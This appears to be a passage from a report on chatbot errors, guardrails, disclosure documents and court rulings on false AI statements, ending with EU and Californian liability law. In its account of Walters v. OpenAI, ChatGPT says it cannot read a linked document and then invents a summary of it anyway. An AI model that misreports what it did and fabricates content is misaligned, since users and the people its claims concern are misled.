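The last guardrail limits the actions an answer can trigger. The clinic's bot might be able to offer a consultation but not book laser treatment, which would need a dermatologist's approval. The visitor would still have read the false claim that Dr Lindqvist was a dermatologist, but it could not have led directly to the removal of a mole.

Amer and colleagues explain why limits on actions can be exact when filters on text cannot. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text breaks the policy. Otherwise, every filter wrongly blocks or passes infinitely many texts.

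A filter can enforce a ban on particular phrases by searching for them, but it can't reliably identify every program that would ever delete a patient's file. If a program's only instruction to delete the file comes at the very end, the filter has to determine whether the program ever reaches that instruction. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Amer and colleagues use a related result by the logician Kurt Gödel to show that no filter can both block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one.

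The theorem does not show that guardrails are ineffective, and it sets no minimum error rate. Real models stop at a maximum length, so they can produce only a finite number of texts. A perfect filter for those texts exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. The theorem also does not account for how likely each text is. A filter could be wrong about infinitely many strange texts and still be right about nearly everything that visitors see.

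It does rule out a general promise of perfection. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies about meaning or effects state a tolerated error rate and the kind of use it covers. The clinic could ask its software firm for fewer than one false qualification in 1,000 answers about staff. It could test that target much more easily than a promise that the bot will never say anything false.

Actions are easier to control because the software doesn't have to predict them from a text. It can stop a program that is about to take a forbidden action. This works if and only if the list of forbidden actions is clear and the software observes every action and can stop it. For example, a strict list of permitted sites could have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare statistics website.

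The same approach doesn't work when the harm lies in the content of a permitted action. Suppose the clinic lets its bot email patients about their medicines. The software can check that each email goes to the right address, but an email with the wrong dose would pass that check. The clinic would still need to compare the dose with the prescription before the email goes out.

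## What developers and deployers disclose

To choose its guardrails, the clinic needs to know where its bot is likely to go wrong. The AI company and the software firm have most of that information, so the clinic depends on what they tell it.

### Four readers and their decisions

A *model card* describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A *system card* covers a whole product, including its tools and safeguards, although companies use the two terms loosely. Both documents are written mainly for specialists, and other readers need something different.

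| Disclosure | Main reader | Decision it should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | Engineers, auditors, researchers | Which model to use or test further |
| Documentation and instructions | Deployer | Which topics to allow, what to check and when to retest |
| Notice or uncertainty label | End user | Whether to act on this answer, check it or ask a person |
| Incident report | The public, including other deployers | Whether the same fault could affect them |

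A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes appears beside true and false answers alike, so it could not have helped the clinic's visitor tell which she had received. A label reading "not found on our staff page" would have given her a reason to call the clinic.

### One product described twice

Suppose the software firm sells its bot to a hundred clinics. It could describe the same product in either of these ways:

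| Subject | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | "May make mistakes" | A wrong qualification in 9 of 600 answers about staff (1.5%); a wrong price in 6 of 600 answers about prices (1%) |
| Test conditions | "Rigorously tested" | Questions in English from three clinics' emails, with a current staff page; a nurse with no stake in the bot marked the answers |
| Known weakness | "Works best with complete information" | Without a staff page, a wrong qualification in 84 of 600 answers (14%) |
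| Excluded uses | "Not a substitute for professional advice" | Symptoms, medicines and the choice between treatments |
| Incidents | "Some users may have seen inaccurate information" | From 3 to 19 May, after a model update, the bot gave 41 visitors to six clinics a wrong qualification |

A clinic that gets 2,000 questions a year about its staff could expect the bot to state false qualifications in about 30 answers, or 280 if it lost access to the staff page. That is a good reason to answer such questions with a link. The clinic might accept errors about prices, because the receptionist confirms the price before treatment. If many of its visitors write in Polish, it would know to run its own test. A warning that the bot "may make mistakes" doesn't help with any of these decisions, because it is true whether the error rate is one in ten or one in a million.

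### Scores for model developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

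Part of the fall comes from the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition set stricter requirements for several indicators and added companies that had not taken part before. But six returning companies lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), so the new companies don't account for the whole fall. Some companies also stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

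The total score is a poor guide for a deployer. About a third of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, data workers' pay and water use. These matter for public policy but won't help a clinic decide which questions its bot may answer. The more useful indicators for a deployer cover prohibited uses, documentation for responsible use, change logs and the numerical precision of the model that customers receive. Precision matters because changing it can make an abstention threshold unreliable.

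The index also measures openness rather than performance, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean its models make fewer mistakes. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A buyer therefore can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorised answers.

### Missing safety information about agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) filled in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used AI agents. They relied on public documents, demos and correspondence with companies, and did not test the agents. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, though only four sent substantive comments.

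Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%). That share was 44% for chat products, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 66% for the platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four of the 30 had a system card for the agent itself, and a card for the underlying model may not cover what happens once the model can send emails or change records.

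The index covers what was public at the end of 2025. Some vendors may disclose more to business customers under contract, but that would not help a clinic that is still comparing products.

Business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, which is reasonable because the customer runs the website. But several platforms also make guardrails optional and publish little about built-in protections. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. Each can easily assume that the other has tested the model for the customer's particular use.

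### What the largest companies say about overreliance

Most large deployers are not AI companies, and their public statements are harder to compare. In *Unmitigated?*, a companion to their Delphi survey, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for 24 AI risks in the documents of 200 listed companies: the world's 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model coded passages from 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and people checked the result for each company and risk. A company "acknowledged" a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

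| Acknowledged in public documents | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate and 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% (12.4–24.6) |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% (4.3–13.3) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% (0.6–5.5) |
| None of the 24 risks | 32% | 62% (54–70) |

Ninety-six of the 100 largest companies deploy AI in their work or products. Even in the sectors that the Delphi experts considered extremely vulnerable to overreliance, only 13% of these companies mentioned it.

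However, an omission from an annual report is weak evidence of what a company does in practice. A bank could train every clerk to check AI output without telling its shareholders. Some statements about staff who accept wrong answers may also have counted as "false information". The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because it contains only listed companies.

Companies' descriptions of their remedies are not much more informative. Of the largest 100, 68 acknowledged at least one AI risk and 71 described at least one measure against such risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure was for. If a bank reports only that people oversee its AI, an investor can't tell whether those people check loan decisions for bias or legal memos for invented cases.

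### Medical warnings in chatbot answers

End users are most likely to see disclosure in the answer itself. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models explicitly stated that they were not medical professionals. Several generations of models were given 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models on the questions, and from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models on the images.

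The starting figure for questions, 26.3%, comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may not represent the chatbots of 2022. The final figure for images is doubtful because the published rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash alone attached disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

The count also depends heavily on the definition of a disclaimer, which in the first study excluded advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) included such advice and found it in 97% of 908 answers from four models. The advice was more pressing when the patient's problem was more urgent. Both studies tested Grok 3, which attached no disclaimers in the first study but explicitly told patients to seek professional help in 89%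 of its answers in the second.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to mental health questions and found a recommendation to consult a professional in 85% of them and a "not a doctor" disclaimer in 11%. The first figure may be somewhat high, because a language model did the counting and human coders found fewer recommendations in a test sample (74%, against the model's 85%). Patients and carers received the recommendation 95% of the time and clinicians 66%, which is a sensible difference because a psychiatrist asking about a patient is already a mental health professional.

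Disclaimers varied enormously between models. Twenty-one of the 41 used them in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus used them in 91%. There was no steady decline across generations either:

| Model | "Not a doctor" disclaimer in answers to patients |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% |

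A deployer that relies on the model to warn its users could therefore lose the warning by switching to a newer or cheaper model. Putting the warning in the product would be safer.

Disclaimer rates for images are even less consistent. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 83% of written answers about back pain but 28% of 50 answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, the rates for hip X-rays ranged from 60% to 97%.

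Fewer disclaimers do not necessarily leave users worse off. Most people already know that a chatbot isn't a doctor, and *But it sounded confident* found that disclaimers were only modestly and inconsistently linked to people's willingness to seek a second opinion. A response can instead tell the reader what to do, such as see a doctor this week because a mole has bled. The large studies that counted disclaimers also tested models through their programming interfaces, so they would have missed any permanent notice that a product shows beside the chat.

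### Whether the documents get read

Some disclosure documents are too long for most of the people they might help. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns 28 of these documents into trading cards for comparing models, lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, or about two hours' reading. A practice manager choosing a chatbot probably won't finish it, though nobody has shown how many people do.

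Many models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download, have a short model card or none. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a third of the models had no card, and the median card was about 238 words long. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 32,111 cards from 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation, the two sections a deployer needs most. Those figures are old, but the median length reported in 2025 leaves little room for detailed test results.

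Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase for the models with new cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study without an intervention, found that the most popular of 66,909 models had longer cards than the unpopular ones. This doesn't show that long cards attract users, because well-known developers may have both more users and more time to write.

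Downloads are the wrong measure of safety because an informative model card can reduce them. A hospital might decide against a model, for example, after reading that it has never been tested on children. In a better experiment, researchers would give one group of software firms the vague entries for the clinic's bot and another group the useful ones, then count how many firms in each group barred questions about qualifications or tested the bot without a staff page.

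### Readers who can act

Disclosure can also shift work to people who can't do it. The visitor could look up Dr Lindqvist in a public register, but she couldn't find out whether the bot had access to the staff page. If she had been asking for her father, he would never have seen the warning. Publishing an error rate is a poor substitute for correcting the errors. If the software firm could remove most false qualifications with one more instruction, it should add that instruction.

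Defenders of disclosure can reply that it doesn't depend on patients reading the documents. One engineer at the software firm can read 28,000 words on behalf of a hundred clinics, and an auditor or a court can use a document that no customer has opened. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards and safety records already matter in US negligence law, because courts ask what was reasonable as well as what was usual. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not fitting a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They also cite interviews in the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. Their argument concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced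 models, but the reasoning about cheap precautions would apply equally to a clinic's chatbot.

There is some evidence that disclosure can change companies' behaviour even if the public ignores it. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government made them report the figures. Emissions are easier to compare than chatbot errors, though, and those reports were compulsory. Pressure on AI companies to disclose voluntarily has had less lasting results. In reports requested for the transparency index in 2024, developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, but scores fell the next year.

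The reply works only if the documents contain information that an auditor or a court can use, which companies have a reason to leave out. A record of 9 wrong qualifications in 600 answers would show that the software firm knew about the problem, so the firm has a reason to say only that its product "may make mistakes", which commits it to no specific claim. Kierans and colleagues expect good records to protect responsible companies, but records would protect this firm only if it had also acted on what it found.

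Customers can change that incentive by making test results a condition of purchase. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in the transparency index, all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that business customers may already have some influence. A small clinic has little bargaining power, but a hospital group could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the vendor provides error rates for each task and notice of every model change.

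## Court rulings on false AI statements

A warning that AI makes mistakes may do little for readers, but a company can use it as a defence by arguing that anyone who believed the answer should have known better. Two courts, a year apart, responded very differently to that argument. A court in the US state of Georgia found that a reasonable reader in a journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's false accusation as fact. A court in Munich held that people may take a self-contained AI summary at face value, and that Google was liable even though readers could have checked the links.

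The table sets these two rulings beside three others.

| Case | Defendant's role | False statement | Main defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia, February 2024 | Deployer | Travellers can claim a bereavement discount after flying | The airline does not answer for its chatbot, and the correct policy was one click away | C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees |
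| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025 | Model developer and deployer | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | No reasonable reader would have believed it | Claim dismissed |
| *Campact v. xAI*, Hamburg, September 2025 | Model developer and deployer | Taxpayers help to fund a campaign group | None on whether the claim was true | Preliminary ban on repeating it |
| Consumer association v. Aesthetify, Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Deployer | Two doctors are medical specialists | The chatbot acted autonomously, and customers know that AI makes mistakes | Ban on repeating it, and €260 in costs |
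| Two publishers v. Google, Munich, 28 May 2026 | Model developer and deployer | A publisher runs subscription scams | A search engine only displays other websites' information | Preliminary ban on repeating most of the claims |

None of the five defendants was a company that had only trained a model for others to use. The rulings are therefore much better evidence about deployers' liability than about the liability of such a developer.

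### An airline and a clinic

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already flown. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference between the full and bereavement fares.

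Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer and that Moffatt could have followed the link. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another or have to check one against the other.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that this case and the Hamm ruling may be part of a trend towards "strict" liability, under which a company is liable however careful it was. Strict liability goes further than the Canadian decision, in which the tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. A more careful airline might have won. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model.

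The Hamm case closely resembles the invented one about Dr Lindqvist. Two doctors known on social media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick run Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments. On 3 April 2025, the company's chatbot answered three questions about their qualifications. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments, and each time offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two specialist titles do not exist.

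The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, so no patient had to show harm. The judgment it published records three main defences:

- The chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct.
- The company could not have foreseen the error, because a contractor had trained the bot only on the company's own texts, which contained no false titles.
- Customers know that AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate.

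The Higher Regional Court in Hamm treated the chatbot as the company's tool for communicating with customers. The company had quickly fixed the chatbot by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, which the judges took as proof that the company had enough control over it. The law firm HÄRTING points out that nobody can foresee every answer when setting up such a system, so a company may learn of a violation only after it has happened.

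The judges thought this error was foreseeable because people considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company's website advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked there. This finding is better evidence than the repair alone that deployers could often have prevented the harm. But it was only a fallback, because the court's main view was that the company had broken competition law itself, which made foreseeability irrelevant. The court left open whether the same applies when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

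On the third defence, the judges knew of no general rule that consumers check what chatbots tell them. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes. They added that the company would hardly have chosen a chatbot to deal with customers if customers distrusted chatbots. The court cited no research for this, but the survey in which many Americans thought a chatbot was a database gives its view some support.

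Under German competition law, Aesthetify was also responsible for its contractor's work. The court had no reason to decide whether the company could recover money from the contractor or from whoever trained the model.

### A journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

Frederick Riehl, a journalist for a gun website, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* recounts that he already had a copy of the complaint and a press release about it. ChatGPT correctly summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read the file, but after several more attempts it produced a summary anyway. According to that summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

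Riehl was on the foundation's board and found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court dismissed the case without a trial, for three separate reasons:

- *Meaning*: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the summary as stating facts about Walters.
- *Fault*: Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and as a public figure he had to meet an even stricter standard.
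- *Damage*: Walters admitted that he had suffered none.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would produce false information. The court replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for all errors, however hard it tried to avoid them, and that nobody could then operate a large language model. The court also accepted evidence from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary.

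Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, objects that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so the company will probably always meet it. A better-prepared claimant could argue, as in the tugboat case, that usual practice is not always reasonable. Walters could have asked, for example, why ChatGPT would summarise a document after replying that it could not read it, and how much it would have cost to prevent that. Of the five rulings, Walters's is the only one in which the court looked closely at a company's efforts to make its model more accurate, and all the expert evidence came from one side.

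The Hamburg case concerned Grok, a chatbot made by xAI that has its own account on the social network X. In a German post, Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers helped fund Campact, a campaign group. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that xAI had to prove the claim true and did not try to.

The Hamburg judges saw no sign that X users would take a post less seriously because a chatbot had written it. Grok had described its statements as based on facts, which in the judges' view gave them extra authority. The judges held xAI liable because it ran the account and had adopted the statement by presenting it there. A company renting another company's model would also have been liable on those grounds, so the ruling does little to clarify xAI's responsibility as a developer.

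### Google's "own statement" in Munich

In January 2026, Google showed AI Overviews for two searches that paired Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Both overviews began with "Yes", linked the publisher to unrelated firms and included the accusation that it lured customers into subscriptions. One also described bills for services after supposed phone calls.

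The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites. That is a good defence in Germany for ordinary search results, because a search engine is normally liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. But a company that makes content its own is liable for it like any other author. The regional court LG München I (2026) decided that the overviews were Google's own statements.

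The judges attributed the overviews to Google partly because of their wording. The overviews answered the question directly, sorted the accusations under headings that the linked pages did not use, and gave advice on what to do. Another reason was that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

That reasoning covers far more than hallucinations, because every summary rewords its sources. Some of the complaints about the publishers may have come from customer reviews. The judges held that Google had made the complaints its own by rephrasing them, and that anonymous reviews did not prove them true. A grounding check might have passed them, since the reviews appeared to support them.

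The judges put more weight on claims that appeared in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms, and the source listed first was a law firm's warning about a different business. Google could have found this out by comparing the overview with the pages it linked to. This is a stronger reason than the wording, because it shows that the falsehood began in the overview, not on a website or with a reader who misunderstood one.

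The publishers also had nobody else to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never accused them of anything, so a court could not order those owners to stop. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the victim of a false claim that took some investigation to disprove would have no remedy against anyone. This is a good argument against limiting Google's duty to obvious cases, but a weaker one for making Google liable before anyone complains, because a duty to investigate every complaint properly would also give victims a remedy.

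The court did not fully settle that point. It considered that a duty to check might begin only when someone reports a possible violation, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. Google may therefore have lost partly because it did not check the overview after the complaints, and not only because the overview appeared. A company that corrected a false summary within hours could still argue that the Munich ruling does not apply to it.

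Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, protected search engines in 2018 partly because people could not use the internet without them. The Munich judges said people can manage without AI Overviews because the links already make the mass of information usable. Google also claimed that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but gave the court no evidence. The Georgia court accepted a similar concern about language models in general.

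Google had changed the overview by the time of the hearing, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The judges still saw a risk that the old claims would return, because Google had not signed a promise to pay a penalty if they did. They banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The publishers lost on two claims. The first concerned a statement that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The judges did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The second concerned an alleged statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The judges found no such statement in either overview and held that Google was not responsible for opinions readers formed themselves. This is puzzling, because the first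 overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends by warning of a well-known scheme that sells subscriptions and collects debts in this way. Perhaps the judges thought the warning described the scheme and not the publishers, but they did not explain this.

### Readers, warnings and the law

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The Munich judges were willing to assume this, but held that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if the reader could have disproved it with further research.

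The judges relied on a rule from German press law about people who read only the front page. If a headline makes a complete claim, a newspaper cannot defend it by printing the truth on page five, because many people will never read that far. The judges thought that an AI Overview works the same way. It gives a complete answer, and nothing in the two Overviews in question suggested that they might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check.

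Like the judges in Hamm, they used the company's business model as an argument against it, reasoning that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. That is a little too strong, since a summary that needs checking can still save time by showing readers where to look, but a company that offers quick answers has weak grounds to object when people read them quickly.

Much of the difference between the Munich and Georgia rulings comes from who the readers were. Riehl had the original complaint, had inside knowledge of the foundation and never believed the accusation. The Georgia court asked what a reasonable reader in his position would have thought. The Munich judges had to consider anyone who might search for the publisher, including customers who knew nothing about it. If a bank employee had asked ChatGPT about Walters and refused him a loan because of the invented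 accusation, the argument that nobody would have believed it would be much weaker, and Walters could probably have shown some damage.

The warnings also differed. OpenAI warned in its terms of use and several other notices that ChatGPT could be wrong. More importantly, ChatGPT had replied that it could not open the document and that its information ended at a certain date. Those replies gave Riehl a specific reason to doubt that summary, which a permanent notice cannot give. The Google overviews carried the label "AI Overview" in German and a small menu with more information about the source, but the judges found no sign of unreliability in the text itself. In Hamm, the clinic relied on the public's supposed knowledge of AI, not on a notice beside the chat.

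The Georgia case is therefore the only one of these in which a company's actual warnings helped it win, and nobody can tell how much they contributed, because Riehl would probably have recognised the error without them. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing such cases. The Munich ruling does not settle whether a clear warning above every overview would protect Google. Its reasoning suggests that a general notice would not help much, because users' ability to check a false statement would still not excuse it.

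Warnings also raise a problem of fairness, because they inform the reader, while the victim of defamation is someone else. Walters had not used ChatGPT to look himself up, and the publishers would not have heard about every purchase their customers decided against. A warning protects such people only if readers act on it, and the experiments with physics questions suggest that many do not.

The two courts also applied different law. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault and, in practice, some harm. The publishers only wanted Google to stop, and German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. Because the main accusations were damaging, Google also had to show that they were true. If the German rules had applied in Georgia, Walters's case would have depended mainly on what a reader would have understood. Under Georgia's rules, the publishers would have had to prove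 negligence, although the similar overview eight days after their first complaint would have been useful evidence.

Differences in facts and law explain most of the contrast between the rulings, but the courts also made different assumptions about how users behave. The Georgia judge expected a warned and experienced user to verify the output, while the Munich judges saw no reason for a typical user to do so. An article on the media-law blog Inforrm argues that the Georgia court's assumption will become harder to defend as people come to trust AI more. It also predicts that a claim like Walters's would be hard to win in England, where claimants must show serious harm, because the only known reader did not believe the accusation. An English court could therefore reject such a claim without deciding whether warnings work.

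### Other German rulings on AI search

A regional court in Frankfurt had considered Google's liability earlier, on 10 September 2025, in a case that a surgeon brought under competition law. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the judges accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. They dismissed the case because the overview was not false, so their view on liability did not affect the result.

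A Berlin court took a very different view of AI Overviews on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company had complained that the overviews and Google's chatbot-like AI Mode listed cheap imitations when users asked for alternatives to its scents. The company wanted to stop Google from naming its brands in such answers.

LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the trademark claim against Google. Under European trademark law, a company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. The judges thought that a reasonably attentive user would recognise the AI text as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write content of its own. They also found that Google did not steer the text's content, which depended on what others had published, and that it did not need a disclaimer to distance itself from the text.

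Both rulings can be right about the law. The Berlin case was about a trademark, and the websites in question did compare the perfumes with imitations, so the court did not have to decide who is responsible for an accusation that the AI invented. But the courts disagree about the facts of who controls the content and whom users take to be its author. Users presumably have the same idea of who wrote an overview whether it is about perfume or a publisher.

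The newest of these rulings again went against Google. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported on 8 October that a regional court in Aachen had issued a preliminary injunction over false claims about a senior hospital doctor. The claims appeared in AI Mode, one of the two features that the Berlin judges had described as a search format.

### Appeals and unsettled questions

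Google announced in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), but no decision on that appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The Hamm ruling was not final either. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which had not publicly ruled by then. In late November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026) was already citing the Hamm ruling as a warning to insurance brokers.

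BRAK's *BGH warnt Anwälte vor blinder Übernahme aus KI-Texten* reports that the Federal Court of Justice warned lawyers that copying AI text into an appeal could make the appeal inadmissible. The warning concerns a professional's duty to check, and gives little indication of how the court would treat a clinic whose customers did not check the AI text.

Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging, although they rest on different statutes. Courts in Hamburg, Hamm, Munich and Aachen each ordered a company to stop repeating false statements that its AI had presented to the public. But three of those four orders were preliminary. In such proceedings, judges decide quickly and need only find the facts sufficiently likely, so a full trial could end differently. Decisions by regional courts also do not bind other courts, as the Berlin ruling shows. Rulings by a small-claims tribunal in Canada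 and a trial court in Georgia do not bind courts elsewhere either.

The cases are also unusually clear. Nobody disputed that Dr Rick and Dr Nick lacked the specialist titles, and xAI did not try to defend Grok's claim. Courts have less often considered answers that are partly true, or correct but misleading because they leave something out.

Most of the orders only required a company to stop the false statements, which is much cheaper than compensating everyone who believed them. Of the five main cases, only Moffatt's ended in damages, and the loss there was easy to calculate. Dr Lindqvist's patient would have a harder case, since she would have to show that she chose the clinic because of the false title and that a dermatologist would have treated the mole differently. If she sued the AI company instead of the clinic, almost nothing in these rulings would help her, but product liability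 law might.

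## Laws, reporting duties and the speed of deployment

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even if they took care to avoid them. Europe's previous rules dated from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether they covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software and AI systems. Under the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. The skin clinic's chatbot could therefore come under the directive when the AI company replaces the model behind it.

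### Claims for injury in Europe

Dr Lindqvist's patient would have to prove that the bot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court must presume a defect if a company withholds that evidence, if the bot broke a safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may have to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

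These rules give firms less reason to keep vague records. A software firm might have to hand over bad test results, but one that never tested its bot would have little evidence to rebut a presumption that the bot was defective.

The patient could claim against the software firm as the bot's manufacturer and against the AI company as the maker of a component. The AI company would escape liability if it showed that the fault lay in the finished bot's design, for example because the software firm had never connected the bot to the staff page.

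Her claim could still fail, because information is not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The advice injured a reader, but the court held that it did not make the newspaper a defective product. The bot's false sentence resembles that column, but it also results from the way the software works, and software is now a product. Courts will have to decide whether to treat such a sentence as information or as a defect in the software.

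The directive also leaves out most of the losses in the chatbot cases that have reached court. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive would not cover Jake Moffatt's overpriced air ticket or damage to a publisher's reputation.

A second proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about bringing such rules back. A Green member argued for them: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents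 with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. The Product Liability Directive is little help there because it covers only products on the market or in service.

### California's AB 316 and two bills in Congress

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants in California therefore can no longer argue, as Air Canada did, that a chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

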